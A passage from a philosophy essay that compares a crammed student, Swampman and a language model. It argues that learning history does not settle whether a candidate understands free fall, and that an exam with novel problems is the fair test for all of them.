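| Selection or feedback shaped the relevant states | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Yes, though perhaps for predicting text |
| Got the words from earlier speakers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learned from a child-sized amount of language | Yes | Yes | No, has learned from none | No |
| Has dropped things and seen them fall | Yes | Yes | No | No, except perhaps in simulations |
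| Would do well on new questions | No | Yes | Yes | The examiner has to find out |

The crammed student has nearly all of the learning history that understanding is said to require, but understands free fall least, so the right history isn't enough for understanding. Swampman has none of that history and can answer whatever the examiner asks. Anyone who says Swampman doesn't understand has to accept that his lack of understanding would never show in anything he did.

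An adult who has learned about a subject only from books is the closest human comparison for the model. Nobody would mark this person down for never having done an experiment in orbit, or for having learned every fact about space stations from other people. An examiner might reasonably go beyond textbook questions, since someone who has only read about a subject can miss what everyone in a laboratory takes for granted. The model should be assessed in the same way.

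Some claims do seem to depend on the past, such as the earlier claim that an AI therapist understands its patient Alex but not Alex's double, whom it has never met. "Understands" here partly means having got to know a particular person. The exam tests understanding of free fall, which doesn't involve getting to know anyone.

For this exam, the examiner can use the candidates' histories to choose the questions. It would be sensible to ask the student which textbook and past papers they used, assume that the model has read all of them, and give both candidates some problems that don't appear in any of those sources.
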